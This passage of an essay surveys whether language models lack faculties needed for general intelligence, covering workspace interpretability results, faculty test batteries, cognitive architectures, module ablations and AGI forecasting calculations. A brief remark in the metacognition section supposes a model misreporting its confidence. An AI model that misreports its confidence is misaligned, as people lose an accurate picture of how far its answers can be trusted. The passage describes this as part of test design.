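In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, a word that was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

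The workspace theory also predicts that many processes can read the same content. A single edit replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In a wider set of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that had appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap.

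The most informative experiment showed that some tasks do not depend on the workspace. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal state. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the network used the information in at least two ways, and only one of them went through the part that the lens can detect.

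Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position was similarly selective. The most severe version cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice tests or on extracting answers from a text. The removal also hurt performance on school mathematics much less when the model could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once.

Nobody built this division into the network, and it was there before post-training. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the brain theory, suggest that any system that has to chain steps of reasoning and reuse the results may converge on a workspace (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited). Alternatively, the network may have picked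 up the structure by learning to predict text written by people, who have workspaces themselves. A similar finding in a network that learned without human text would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers disagree about how close the resemblance is. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, in the same collection, accept that some internal states are specially available for reasoning and report. They are not convinced that these states form a single system, let alone the full workspace described by the theory, in which separate modules receive everything the workspace broadcasts. The lens selects states for their effect on later words, so it would probably pick out influential states even if they had little else in common. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He finds the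 evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming but declines to judge the comparison with the brain.

Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that their lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that it shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. They do not know what lets information into the workspace. Hugging Face's *J-Space* rightly concludes that finding a shared workspace does not settle whether a model has experiences.

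A more important limit is that the finding may not extend to every missing faculty. A workspace holds information for the task at hand, and training on text rewards that directly. But Dehaene and Naccache point out that the model still has no lasting episodic memory. More training of the same kind can't produce one, because the system has no way to write to it. Training may therefore produce some faculties that engineers didn't design, but engineers have to build the structures that others need to develop.

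The researchers did use neuroscience here, as a guide to what to look for in a finished system. Hassabis had recommended this at the CBMM panel in 2023, saying that AI researchers should now borrow the methods neuroscientists use to analyse brains.

### Scale, new ideas or the brain's learning rules

On the same panel, Hassabis said he had changed his mind about design four or five years earlier, as language models kept improving with size. He thought that neuroscience had supplied a "soup of ideas" but that its influence on AI had perhaps peaked, and that the leading systems were becoming less like the brain. He still saw a role for neuroscience in memory. On DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he said that the lab split its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, and that he expected AGI to need both.

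Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts more weight on scale. He told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he still held "the Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he had written down in 2017. According to this hypothesis, clever techniques matter little compared with computing power, good and plentiful data, long training and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement. He thought continual learning might be unnecessary, or might be solved by longer context windows and similar engineering. He has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells the results of scaling, but the jump in reasoning since 2023 fits it, since developers achieved that jump with more training on a new kind of objective.

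Sutton does not consider language models a success for his bitter lesson. In September 2025 he told Patel that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their actions, and that methods that learn from experience would overtake them. He added that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He thus agrees with the NeuroAI group about animals, even though he made the best-known case against copying human minds.

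Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who signed the NeuroAI proposal, argued to Patel at the end of December 2025 that AI researchers have paid too little attention to the brain's training objectives. An LLM in pre-training has one simple objective, predicting the next token. Evolution may have given the brain many objectives, which switch on at different ages and direct a baby's attention to faces or voices. If so, the brain could learn from less data because its objectives are better. Nobody has written these objectives down in a form engineers could use, and Marblestone wants detailed maps of brains partly to find them.

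For 50 years, Hinton believed that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but by 2023 he no longer did. He argued that people seem to need much less data than neural networks partly because researchers compare students, who already know a great deal, with networks that start from nothing. The gap is much smaller, he argued, when a large language model and an undergraduate learn a new task.

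Hinton still expected engineers to adopt one idea from the brain, called fast weights. These are connections that change quickly to store something for a short time, alongside the slow ones that hold long-term knowledge. They have been a poor fit for today's chips, which save time by applying the same weights to many users' inputs at once. That saving disappears if every conversation changes the weights, so fast weights may be a good idea that the present way of scaling AI makes impractical. The memory modules in Titans and Hope attempt something similar, and their success would depend partly on whether hardware makers find it worth supporting.

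## Would a system with every faculty be generally intelligent?

Even if engineers supply the missing faculties, whether through scale, new ideas or hints from the brain, the system will be generally intelligent only if the list left out nothing important and the parts work together. Hassabis and colleagues did not argue for either condition in 2017. Two groups have since drawn up longer lists of faculties, with ways to test a system for each one. Other researchers have been trying to build minds from parts since the 1980s, so there is some evidence on both conditions.

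### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a list of eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as knowing that one is only guessing. Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal, and include planning, holding back an impulse and switching to another approach. The list also includes two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic ones.

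Memory is the only one of the four faculties (memory, imagination, concepts and language) with its own heading in the longer list. Concept formation counts as a kind of learning. Language falls under perception, generation and learning, and imagination falls mostly under generation and planning. The two lists therefore overlap more than their headings suggest, but the list of four omits attention, metacognition and understanding other people.

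Burnell and colleagues propose testing each of a system's faculties with many different tasks. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should reflect the population, but include only people with at least an upper secondary education, because many real situations require knowledge that people acquire at school.

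The result is a profile showing, for each faculty, the share of people the system outperforms. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would score above the median on all of them. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but a system above the median on all ten would still be more evenly capable than most people.

So far, Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only for three imaginary systems. They say a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence, so each faculty is necessary. They hypothesize that the ten are enough, and acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

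Good results on separate faculties would also not show that the system can combine them. A doctor may know that penicillin is dangerous to people who are allergic to it and remember that a patient has this allergy, but the patient is safe only if the doctor connects the two facts while writing the prescription. Ten faculties can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and no practical test could cover them all.

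To get better tests, Google DeepMind ran a contest on the website Kaggle with $200,000 in prizes. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions. Turn Bench is a set of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one game, the player can gather resources every turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku once spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, added "I must finish what I started", and kept building.

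The model detected its mistake but didn't change its plan, so it showed part of metacognition without the executive function that should follow. The five people who tried the games found them trivial. zxsimon concedes that success at such games may not carry over to real work.

To test metacognition, the same developer suggests inferring a model's confidence from the bets it takes instead of asking how confident it is. If a right answer wins $1 and a wrong one loses $3, a player who wants the most money should answer only when at least 75% sure. A model that reports 60% confidence but still answers is either misreporting its confidence or failing to act on it.

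### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues have already used their test to score real systems. Its ten areas come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving many people many tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others, psychologists group those tests under one broad ability.

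GPT-4 scored 27 in total, less than half of GPT-5's 57. The breakdown for GPT-5 shows how different its weaknesses are.

| Area | GPT-5, out of 10 | Where it lost points |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 10 | None |
| Reasoning on new problems | 7 | Finding rules from examples; adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 4 | Mostly sounds and images |
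| Storing long-term memories | 0 | Everything |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | Inventing facts; some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 4 | Spatial reasoning and scanning, and part of perception |
| Auditory processing | 6 | Rhythm, music and the sounds within words |
| Speed | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. One speed task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, but someone who draws slowly can still be generally intelligent. The lack of lasting memory is much more serious, and Hendrycks and colleagues call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They regard long context windows and searches of stored documents as "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another.

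Whether notes should count as memory is partly a choice about the test. Burnell and colleagues would assess a whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. But they would not let it search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, because the test would then measure its ability to search. Aguilera Briones objects that the psychological theory doesn't settle these choices. Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose the memory conditions and how to weight and combine the areas, and other choices could change the conclusion.

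A score of 100 is also demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as mastery of all the tested abilities, which goes beyond having a college degree. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier tests, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus or can't keep a beat, so the gap between GPT-5's 57 and 100 doesn't measure how far it is from a typical graduate.

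The list of abilities may be incomplete because psychologists found them by studying differences between people, which reveals little about an ability that everyone has to the same degree. For example, nearly every adult knows that a cup still exists after someone puts it in a cupboard, so a test of this would not distinguish between adults, though it might well distinguish an adult from an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues cover some shared abilities under common sense and video understanding, but using the theory does not ensure that they have found them all. Burnell and colleagues depend less on differences between people because they also use experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients.

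In August 2026 the website for the test still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. The score of 57 can't show whether AGI has arrived, because it comes from a much older model.

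### Why averaging matters

Adding up scores lets strength in one faculty make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 90 in nine faculties and 0 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 81, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores, is 0. If the missing faculty is memory, a system with an arithmetic mean of 81 could give excellent advice but never remember a client. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning about their own total score and recommend reporting the full profile with it.

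Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that penalises imbalance. It uses a family of averages,

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

where the s are the scores and p controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. In the example with one zero, p = 0.5 gives 72.9. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24 on this measure (he starts from 58, one point above the sum of the published scores), and GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7.

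Fourati is right that a plain average can hide a serious gap, but his own measure is unreliable when a score is at or near zero. GPT-5's true geometric mean would be 0 because it scored 0 on memory. Fourati reports 16 because he replaces the zero with one millionth. A replacement 100 times as large would have given about 25, although the model would be no better at remembering anything. In the example with nine scores of 90, raising the tenth from 0 to 1 lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 57, which is too large a jump for a system that can remember only one item in a hundred.

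In support of his measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24 is close to the 18% that its Pro version scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That match did not last, because GPT-5.6 Sol later solved most of the puzzles even though its weights still did not learn from use. A low score on the puzzles was evidently not a sign of the missing memory.

How much a missing faculty matters depends on the job. Someone who wants one letter translated may never notice that the system has no lasting memory, but someone who needs help running a business for a year would notice within days.

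### Architectures that already had the parts

Researchers tried to build complete minds from parts long before language models. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, complained in 1973 that psychologists studied one small effect after another without explaining how the effects fit together. He wanted a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes that could support every kind of task. He began building one, called Soar, with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s.

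Soar uses if-then rules to choose actions. Suppose a robot running Soar is at a closed door. One rule proposes pushing it and another proposes pulling it, but no rule ranks one action above the other. Soar treats this situation, called an impasse, as a new problem to solve. It might simulate both actions and find that pulling works. It then stores a new rule to pull when facing a door with this kind of handle, so it won't have to solve the problem again next time.

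John Anderson's ACT-R, another long-running architecture, aims to reproduce how people think, including how long they take and what they forget. Each stored fact has a base activation

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + …)

where the t are the times since each use of the fact, and d is usually 0.5. If someone heard a name once, 100 seconds ago, B is ln(0.1) = −2.3. Hearing it again 4 seconds ago adds 0.5 inside the brackets and raises B to ln(0.6) = −0.5. Facts with higher activation come to mind faster and more reliably, which fits the way people remember things better when they have used them often and recently.

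In 2017, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind" based on what such architectures had in common. It has working memory at the centre, connected to perception, movement, and separate long-term memories for facts and skills. The system selects one action in each cycle of about 50 milliseconds, and complex thought consists of many cycles. They took no position on areas without a consensus, such as emotion and metacognition.

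Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested this model in 2021 with brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. They matched its parts to brain regions and compared its predicted connections with those of six alternatives. The standard model fitted the data best in every task. This is good evidence that the model captures something about the brain, but even a correct diagram of its parts and connections doesn't specify what each part has to learn.

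By 2012 Soar had working memory, episodic memory, a memory for facts, reinforcement learning and a form of mental imagery. It had most of the faculties on Hassabis's early lists but was still far from general intelligence. Soar programs had flown hundreds of simulated missions in an American military exercise in 1997, but people had written thousands of rules about flying and combat for them, and they could do nothing else.

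A defender of the faculties argument can reply that Soar's versions were too weak. Soar stored the situations it met in episodic memory, but it could not recognise most of what a person sees or understand most of what a person says. This reply is fair, but it changes the claim, because having every faculty in some form is no longer enough and the defender has to specify how good each one must be.

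### What modules add to language models

Language models supply much of the broad knowledge that Soar's programmers had to write by hand. In 2023 Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed organising language agents like the older architectures. In their design, a language model replaces the hand-written rules. Engineers add memories for events, facts and skills, and a procedure for choosing between actions such as looking something up, reasoning further or using a tool.

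Researchers find out what each module contributes by removing it and measuring the drop in performance, a test called an ablation. *Gubernaut* (2026), which proposes a module that regulates LLM agents, explains that a faculty profile can't replace this test because it measures the whole agent, and an engineer also needs to know what one component changed.

An early example is the simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each of its 25 characters had a record of events, a process for drawing conclusions from them and a planner. The researchers interviewed the characters, and 100 people ranked how believable the answers were. The full version got a rating of 29.9. The rating fell to 26.9 without the process for drawing conclusions, to 25.6 without the planner as well, and to 21.2 without any of the three parts.

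Each module seemed to help, but how much each one contributes depends on the order in which they are added or removed. Suppose an agent completes 20% of its tasks without extra modules, 25% with memory, 30% with planning and 60% with both. Memory adds 5 points on its own but 30 if planning is already there. The Shapley value from game theory is one fair way to divide the credit. It averages a module's contribution over every possible order. Memory gets (5 + 30)/2 = 17.5 points and planning gets (10 + 35)/2 = 22.5, which add up to the total gain of 40.

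Yingxuan Yang and colleagues applied this method in 2025 to agents with modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They ran each module on either a weaker or a stronger model and tested all 16 combinations. Which module mattered most depended on the task, and reflection, in which the agent reviews its failures, generally contributed little. In 2025, Yuxuan Zhang and colleagues added modules to agents that play video games and also found that the benefit depended on the task. Memory helped most in long puzzles, while a module that turned the picture into a clearer description helped most in visually cluttered arcade games.

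Some modules lose their value as the underlying model improves. A 2025 version of SWE-agent, an early programming agent, had only about 100 lines of code. It had a command line but no separate memory or planner. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed about 65% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, so the model could apparently do most of its own planning. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test at the time, but OpenAI later found that many of its tasks were faulty.

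Memory has been harder to build into models themselves. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 improved greatly when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning, but on tests of learning at work, dedicated memory systems often did no better than a full history. Modules can add abilities, and good combinations can add more than the sum of their separate effects. But these experiments measured success at particular tasks, and none found that completing a set of modules suddenly made an agent generally intelligent.

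### Motivation, a body, other people and reliability

Critics can point to things that a list of faculties leaves out, such as motivation. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, and cover only what it can do. Aguilera Briones notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out autonomous agency and don't say whether performing well when prompted is enough.

A rare condition shows that people can lose much of their motivation and still keep most of their intellectual ability. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions. Some sat for hours doing nothing and said their minds were blank. Yet they could often do a task when asked, and their scores on intelligence tests were close to normal.

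Such a patient arguably still has general intelligence but needs someone else's prompting to use it. The same could be true of an AI system that acts only on request. Engineers can give a system standing goals, so motivation seems less of an obstacle than memory. It is harder to give a system good judgement about which goals to pursue when nobody has told it what matters.

A system with every faculty might also need a body to be generally intelligent. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the Hendrycks test is based on a framework of 16 broad human abilities but leaves out the six that are physical or sensory. By contrast, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor ability half of its score for generality, and four cognitive abilities share the rest. A system that scored 90 on all four and 0 on sensorimotor ability would get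 45 overall.

That weight seems too high for a measure of intelligence. Many children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, never walk, yet they generally develop normal intelligence. Their development shows that skilled movement is not essential to intelligence. It doesn't show that a mind can do without contact with the world, because these children can see, hear and get other people to act for them. A robot that has to work in a kitchen still needs skilled movement, however well it scores on other tests.

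The case for social learning is stronger. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. On problems about space, quantities and causes, both groups got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone, the children got about 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. Much of what adults can do depends on this early advantage, because people learn subjects like arithmetic and medicine from others.

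Burnell and colleagues include social cognition, and they list learning by observation under learning. The shorter list of memory, imagination, concepts and language includes neither. Language models partly make up for this by learning from what people have written, but an apprentice also asks questions, watches a teacher's hands and notices what the teacher leaves out.

Reliability may be missing too. Hassabis often names consistency as a weakness of current systems, but it is not one of his laboratory's ten faculties. Google launched a separate test of consistency in November 2026, with 544 simple prompts (Kelly, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). A model with an independent 99% chance of answering each prompt correctly would make about five mistakes. Its chance of making none would be 0.99⁵⁴⁴, or 0.4%. A system could therefore have every faculty and still be hard to trust with a long series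 of easy tasks.

Each of these additions can be disputed, but together they make it unlikely that a list of four faculties is complete. Completeness is also hard to prove, because researchers can discover that a list lacks something when a system with everything on it fails, and no such system exists yet.

### Inventing Go or rediscovering relativity

Hassabis would check for a missing ingredient by asking a system to invent something. He distinguishes three levels of creativity. A system can blend examples it has seen, as when it draws a new cat after studying many pictures of cats. It can go beyond its examples, as AlphaGo did when it surprised experts with a move in its second game against Lee Sedol. Or it can invent something like Go itself. To test for this third level, he would ask for a game that takes minutes to learn and a lifetime to master, is beautiful, and can be played in an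 afternoon.

Demis Hassabis would test an AI's scientific ability by whether it could rediscover general relativity from earlier physics. At a summit in New Delhi, he said that AGI would come with "true creativity", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). He included the ability to ask the right question, which he thinks separates great scientists from good ones.

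Burnell and colleagues did not make creativity a separate faculty. They argue that people usually call a result creative if it is new and good, that judging what is good is subjective, and that both qualities may be features of intelligent behaviour. Their list covers abilities that creative work needs, such as flexible thinking and knowledge of the world. If they are right, a system with all ten faculties should be able to pass Hassabis's tests without an extra creativity module. If it failed, that would suggest the list was incomplete or the faculties didn't work together.

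A success would be harder to interpret because a narrow program can also invent. In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi produced new board games by recombining the rules of existing ones. It played each game against itself and measured qualities such as how often the lead changed. One result was Yavalath, in which a player wins with four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. A publisher sold it, and people still play it. Yavalath doesn't match Go, but Ludi could only design games of this kind.

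The relativity test has a clearer target, and an answer can be checked against Mercury's orbit. Astronomers already knew that the orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, and Einstein used this figure to test his equations in 1915. The system would have to recognise that its theory was right, since a program that wrote down a million theories might include the correct one by accident.

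The main practical difficulty is the shortage of text. In 2025, Daniel Göttlich and colleagues in Zurich trained a historical language model, whose earliest cutoff was 1913, on about 80 billion tokens. That is less than a hundredth of the text used to train a leading model. If such a model fails to discover relativity, it may lack creativity or may have been trained on too little text. Adding modern text would address the shortage but could also reveal the answer.

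Nearly every person would fail both tests as well, so they suit only a definition of AGI as demanding as Hassabis's.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) raised a more fundamental objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that no practical method can learn human-like thinking from data. If they are right, engineers could not train a system with every faculty on the list, even if the list is complete.

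They imagine an engineer with perfect data about what people do in different situations and any learning method she likes. Her task is to find a program of limited size that responds as a person might. It doesn't have to be right every time, only more often than chance by a margin that isn't negligible. The proof then connects this task to a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable:

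1. **Start with a hard problem.** A source produces pairs of situations and responses. Either some short program gets all of them right, or no short program does meaningfully better than chance. The problem is to tell which.
2. **Assume a fast learner exists.** Give it examples from the source and let it produce a program.
3. **Test the program on new examples.** If it beats chance, the source must be the kind that a short program can get right. If it doesn't, the source must be the other kind.
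4. **Draw the conclusion.** The fast learner would solve the hard problem quickly, which most experts believe is impossible. So there is no such learner.

A source can be simple and still hard to learn. For example, a short program with the right key can decode every encrypted message, but finding the key from examples may take longer than the age of the universe.

The second step of the proof assumes that the learner must work for every source of this kind, including ones that behave like a cipher, but an engineer who wants human-like AI needs a learner that works for only one source, human behaviour. Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in a reply the same year, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He argues that nobody has justified treating human behaviour as if it could follow any pattern at all.

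Guerzhoy also sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a precise definition of "human-like", so that mathematicians could show that human-like behaviour in particular is hard to learn. It would also have to account for the built-in tendencies of real learning systems, which learn some patterns much more easily than others. A convolutional network, for example, is built to process a cat in much the same way whether it appears on the left or the right of a picture. This design helps it learn from pictures but makes it poor at breaking codes.

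The reply is convincing as a response to the proof. Language models predict what people write far better than chance, and the formal task requires only beating chance. This suggests that much of human behaviour is not like a cipher, though it doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues could still be right that some important part of human thinking is too hard to learn from examples of behaviour, but they would have to identify that part and show why it is hard.

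## How do researchers get from missing ideas to a date?

Assuming engineers can in principle build every faculty, some forecasters predict how long it will take by counting the ideas still missing and estimating how fast new ones arrive. Others extrapolate computing power and expect researchers to find the missing ideas along the way. Their dates for AGI range from the late 2020s to after the year 3000.

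### Hassabis's counts and dates

In 2018 Hassabis said that deep learning was only one component of AI and that it might take "another dozen or half-a-dozen breakthroughs" like it, according to Mind Matters (2018). Asked about the main hurdles in an interview for Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he named abstract concepts and transfer, better understanding of language, and getting neural networks to manipulate symbols as older AI programs did. He said DeepMind was a long way from all of these but gave no number or date.

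In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that AGI needed perhaps "one or two more big breakthroughs". He has also told Bloomberg that the number could be a small handful, fewer than five.

His dates have changed more than his list of missing abilities. In May 2023 he thought AGI could be a few years away, or perhaps a decade, as Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*. In January 2025 he told Big Technology three to five years, or 2028 to 2030. A year later he told Kantrowitz five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036. By May 2026 he was back to about 2030 and thought 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. At Stanford that month he said 2030 "plus or minus a year", which Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* also reports.

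Hassabis told Axios he had become more confident because AI agents were starting to work, which suggested that the industry had found the right technical path. He did not say that anyone had solved continual learning.

Taken literally, Hassabis's counts imply a pace. If the number of missing breakthroughs fell from six to two in a little over seven years, one came about every 22 months, and at that pace the last two would arrive around the end of 2029. If the number fell from twelve to one, the last would take only about eight months. But Hassabis has not said which breakthroughs he crossed off, and language, which was on his 2018 list, came mainly from scaling up an existing design. The count can therefore shrink because someone has a new idea or because an idea turns out not to be needed.

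### Old problems and near dates

Sceptics find it odd to list unsolved research problems and then expect AGI within a few years. These problems are decades old. Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in neural networks in 1989, and researchers were publishing on hierarchical planning in reinforcement learning by the early 1990s. Hassabis's lists may also be incomplete.

A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised can put a number on this objection. Suppose that people have tried something n times without success, and that nothing else is known about how hard it is. The chance of at least one success in the next m tries is then

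m / (n + m + 1)

Catastrophic forgetting has been an unsolved problem for about 37 years. If each year counts as one try, the chance that someone solves it in the next four years is 4/42, or about 10%.

The best reply is that calendar years are the wrong unit, because far more people now work on these problems, with far better computers. If the next four years bring as much research as the previous 37, m equals n and the chance rises to about half. Tom Davidson used a refined version of Laplace's rule to forecast AI itself, counting attempts from 1956. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed this and other forecasts with data from late 2022, and listed the choice of unit among the assumptions that matter most to Davidson's result.

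Hassabis can also point to an old problem that was solved quickly. Biologists had worked for 50 years on predicting how a protein folds, and in the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, he recalled that most people thought a solution was at least 10 to 20 years away. DeepMind started on the problem in 2016 and largely solved it by 2020. This shows that once a suitable method exists, a problem's age is a poor guide to how much longer it will take to solve. It is weaker evidence about continual learning, though, because protein folding had a clear measure of success and a database of about 150,000 known structures to learn from.

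Another reply is that no breakthrough may be necessary. Hassabis has estimated about a 50% chance that Transformers alone will be enough. Someone who believes that can name a near date without contradicting themselves, as long as they also allow for a much later one.

### What a count of missing ideas implies

To turn even a correct count of missing ideas into a date, a forecaster needs to know how long each idea takes to find and whether researchers can look for several at once.

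Suppose three ideas are missing and each takes four years to find on average. The simplest assumption is an exponential waiting time, which means that the chance of success is the same every year, here about 22%, however long the search has already lasted. The chance of finding one particular idea within t years is

1 − e^(−t/4)

which is 63% for four years. It is more than half because a few very long searches pull the average up.

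If three teams search independently and at the same time, the chance that all three succeed within four years is 0.63³, or 25%. The last idea takes 7.3 years to arrive on average. The waits get longer as fewer searches remain. On average, the first success takes 4/3 years, the second another 4/2 years, and the third another 4 years.

The outlook is worse if each idea depends on the one before. For example, researchers may be unable to work on planning over months until they have a system that remembers for months. The average wait is then 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 years, and the chance of finding all three within four years is 8%.

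The list may also be incomplete. If there is a 50% chance that AGI needs a fourth idea, and researchers would be looking for it alongside the others, the 25% falls to 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.63), or about 20%.

The same calculation works for other counts, including those that Hassabis gave in 2018 and 2026.

| Missing ideas | Average wait, all at once | Chance within 4 years | Average wait, one after another | Chance within 4 years |
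|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 63% | 4 years | 63% |
| 2 | 6 years | 40% | 8 years | 26% |
| 3 | 7.3 years | 25% | 12 years | 8% |
| 6 | 9.8 years | 6% | 24 years | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.4 years | 0.4% | 48 years | Almost 0 |

Going from six missing ideas to twelve adds less than three years to the average time needed to find them all if researchers can pursue them at once, but 24 years if they have to find them in order. Whether the ideas depend on each other therefore matters at least as much to a forecast as how many there are.

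The four-year average matters even more, and it is also made up. If the three searches run at the same time, an average of two years per idea would raise the chance of finding all three within four years from 25% to 65%, while an average of eight years would lower it to 6%. Nobody has good data for choosing between these averages, because we know the waiting times only for ideas that have already been found.

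An episode from DeepMind's early days fits the assumption that a long search brings success no closer quite well. Hassabis said at Stanford that for what felt like six months, DeepMind's Atari program could not win a single point at Pong, and he began to wonder whether the company had started 10 or 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, which an observer the week before would have had little reason to expect, and before long it was winning whole games.

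The searches are probably not independent. A single discovery about how to update a network's weights safely might provide both lasting memory and continual learning. If one idea solved all three problems, the chance of finding it within four years would be 63% again. But engineers need time to turn ideas into a working system. If that takes a year, researchers have to find all three ideas within three years, and the chance falls from 25% to 15%.

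### Counting past insights

The Median Group, a small research group, tried to estimate the pace of new insights from history. In 2018 it published a list of the insights behind modern AI, going back to China's Han dynasty, and an interactive model that turns the list into a forecast. The group defines an insight as an advance in understanding that lets a machine do more with the same resources, which excludes progress that comes only from bigger computers.

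According to Epoch AI, the model's makers counted the discoveries since 1945 that they judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1997 network design that was once standard for language. They fitted a straight line to the count over time and assumed that new discoveries would keep coming at the same rate. The user then guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found.

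Suppose the list has 80 insights and grows by one a year. If these are 80% of what AGI needs, the total is 100 and the remaining 20 will take 20 years. If they are half, the wait is 80 years, and if they are a tenth, it is 720 years.

Since nobody knows the share, the model also lets users spread their bets with a Pareto distribution, a curve that leaves a lot of room for extreme values. If researchers have found n insights and find r more each year, the chance of having them all after t years is

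1 − (n / (n + rt))^α

where a smaller α means more weight on the possibility that most of the insights are still missing. With n = 80, r = 1 and α = 0.25, the chance is 3% after 12 years, 8% after 32 and 16% after 82, and it takes 1,200 years to reach 50%. Those inputs are only illustrative, but they come close to the results that Epoch AI gives for the model: 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050, 15% by 2100, and a median after the year 3000.

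The distant median therefore comes mainly from the guess about the share of necessary ideas that researchers have already found, and very little from the list. With α = 0.25, there is a 32% chance that they have found less than 1% of what they need. With α = 1, that chance is 1%, and the median wait falls from 1,200 years to 80 with the same history.

Epoch AI also questions the assumption that insights arrive at a steady rate. Researchers may have found the easy ones first, which would make later ones slower to find, or growing investment may speed up the search. Compiling the list of insights also takes judgement, because people recognise an insight as major only after seeing what it led to. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3%.

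### Asking researchers how far they have come

Since 2012, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has asked experienced AI researchers about past progress instead of asking them for forecasts. They estimate how far their own subfield has come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI forecasts, reports that most estimated less than 10%, and that hardly any had noticed progress speeding up.

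Hanson gets a date by assuming that progress continues at the same pace. A subfield that covers 10% of the distance in 20 years needs 200 years to cover the full distance, so 180 years remain. If it covers only 5% in that time, 380 years remain.

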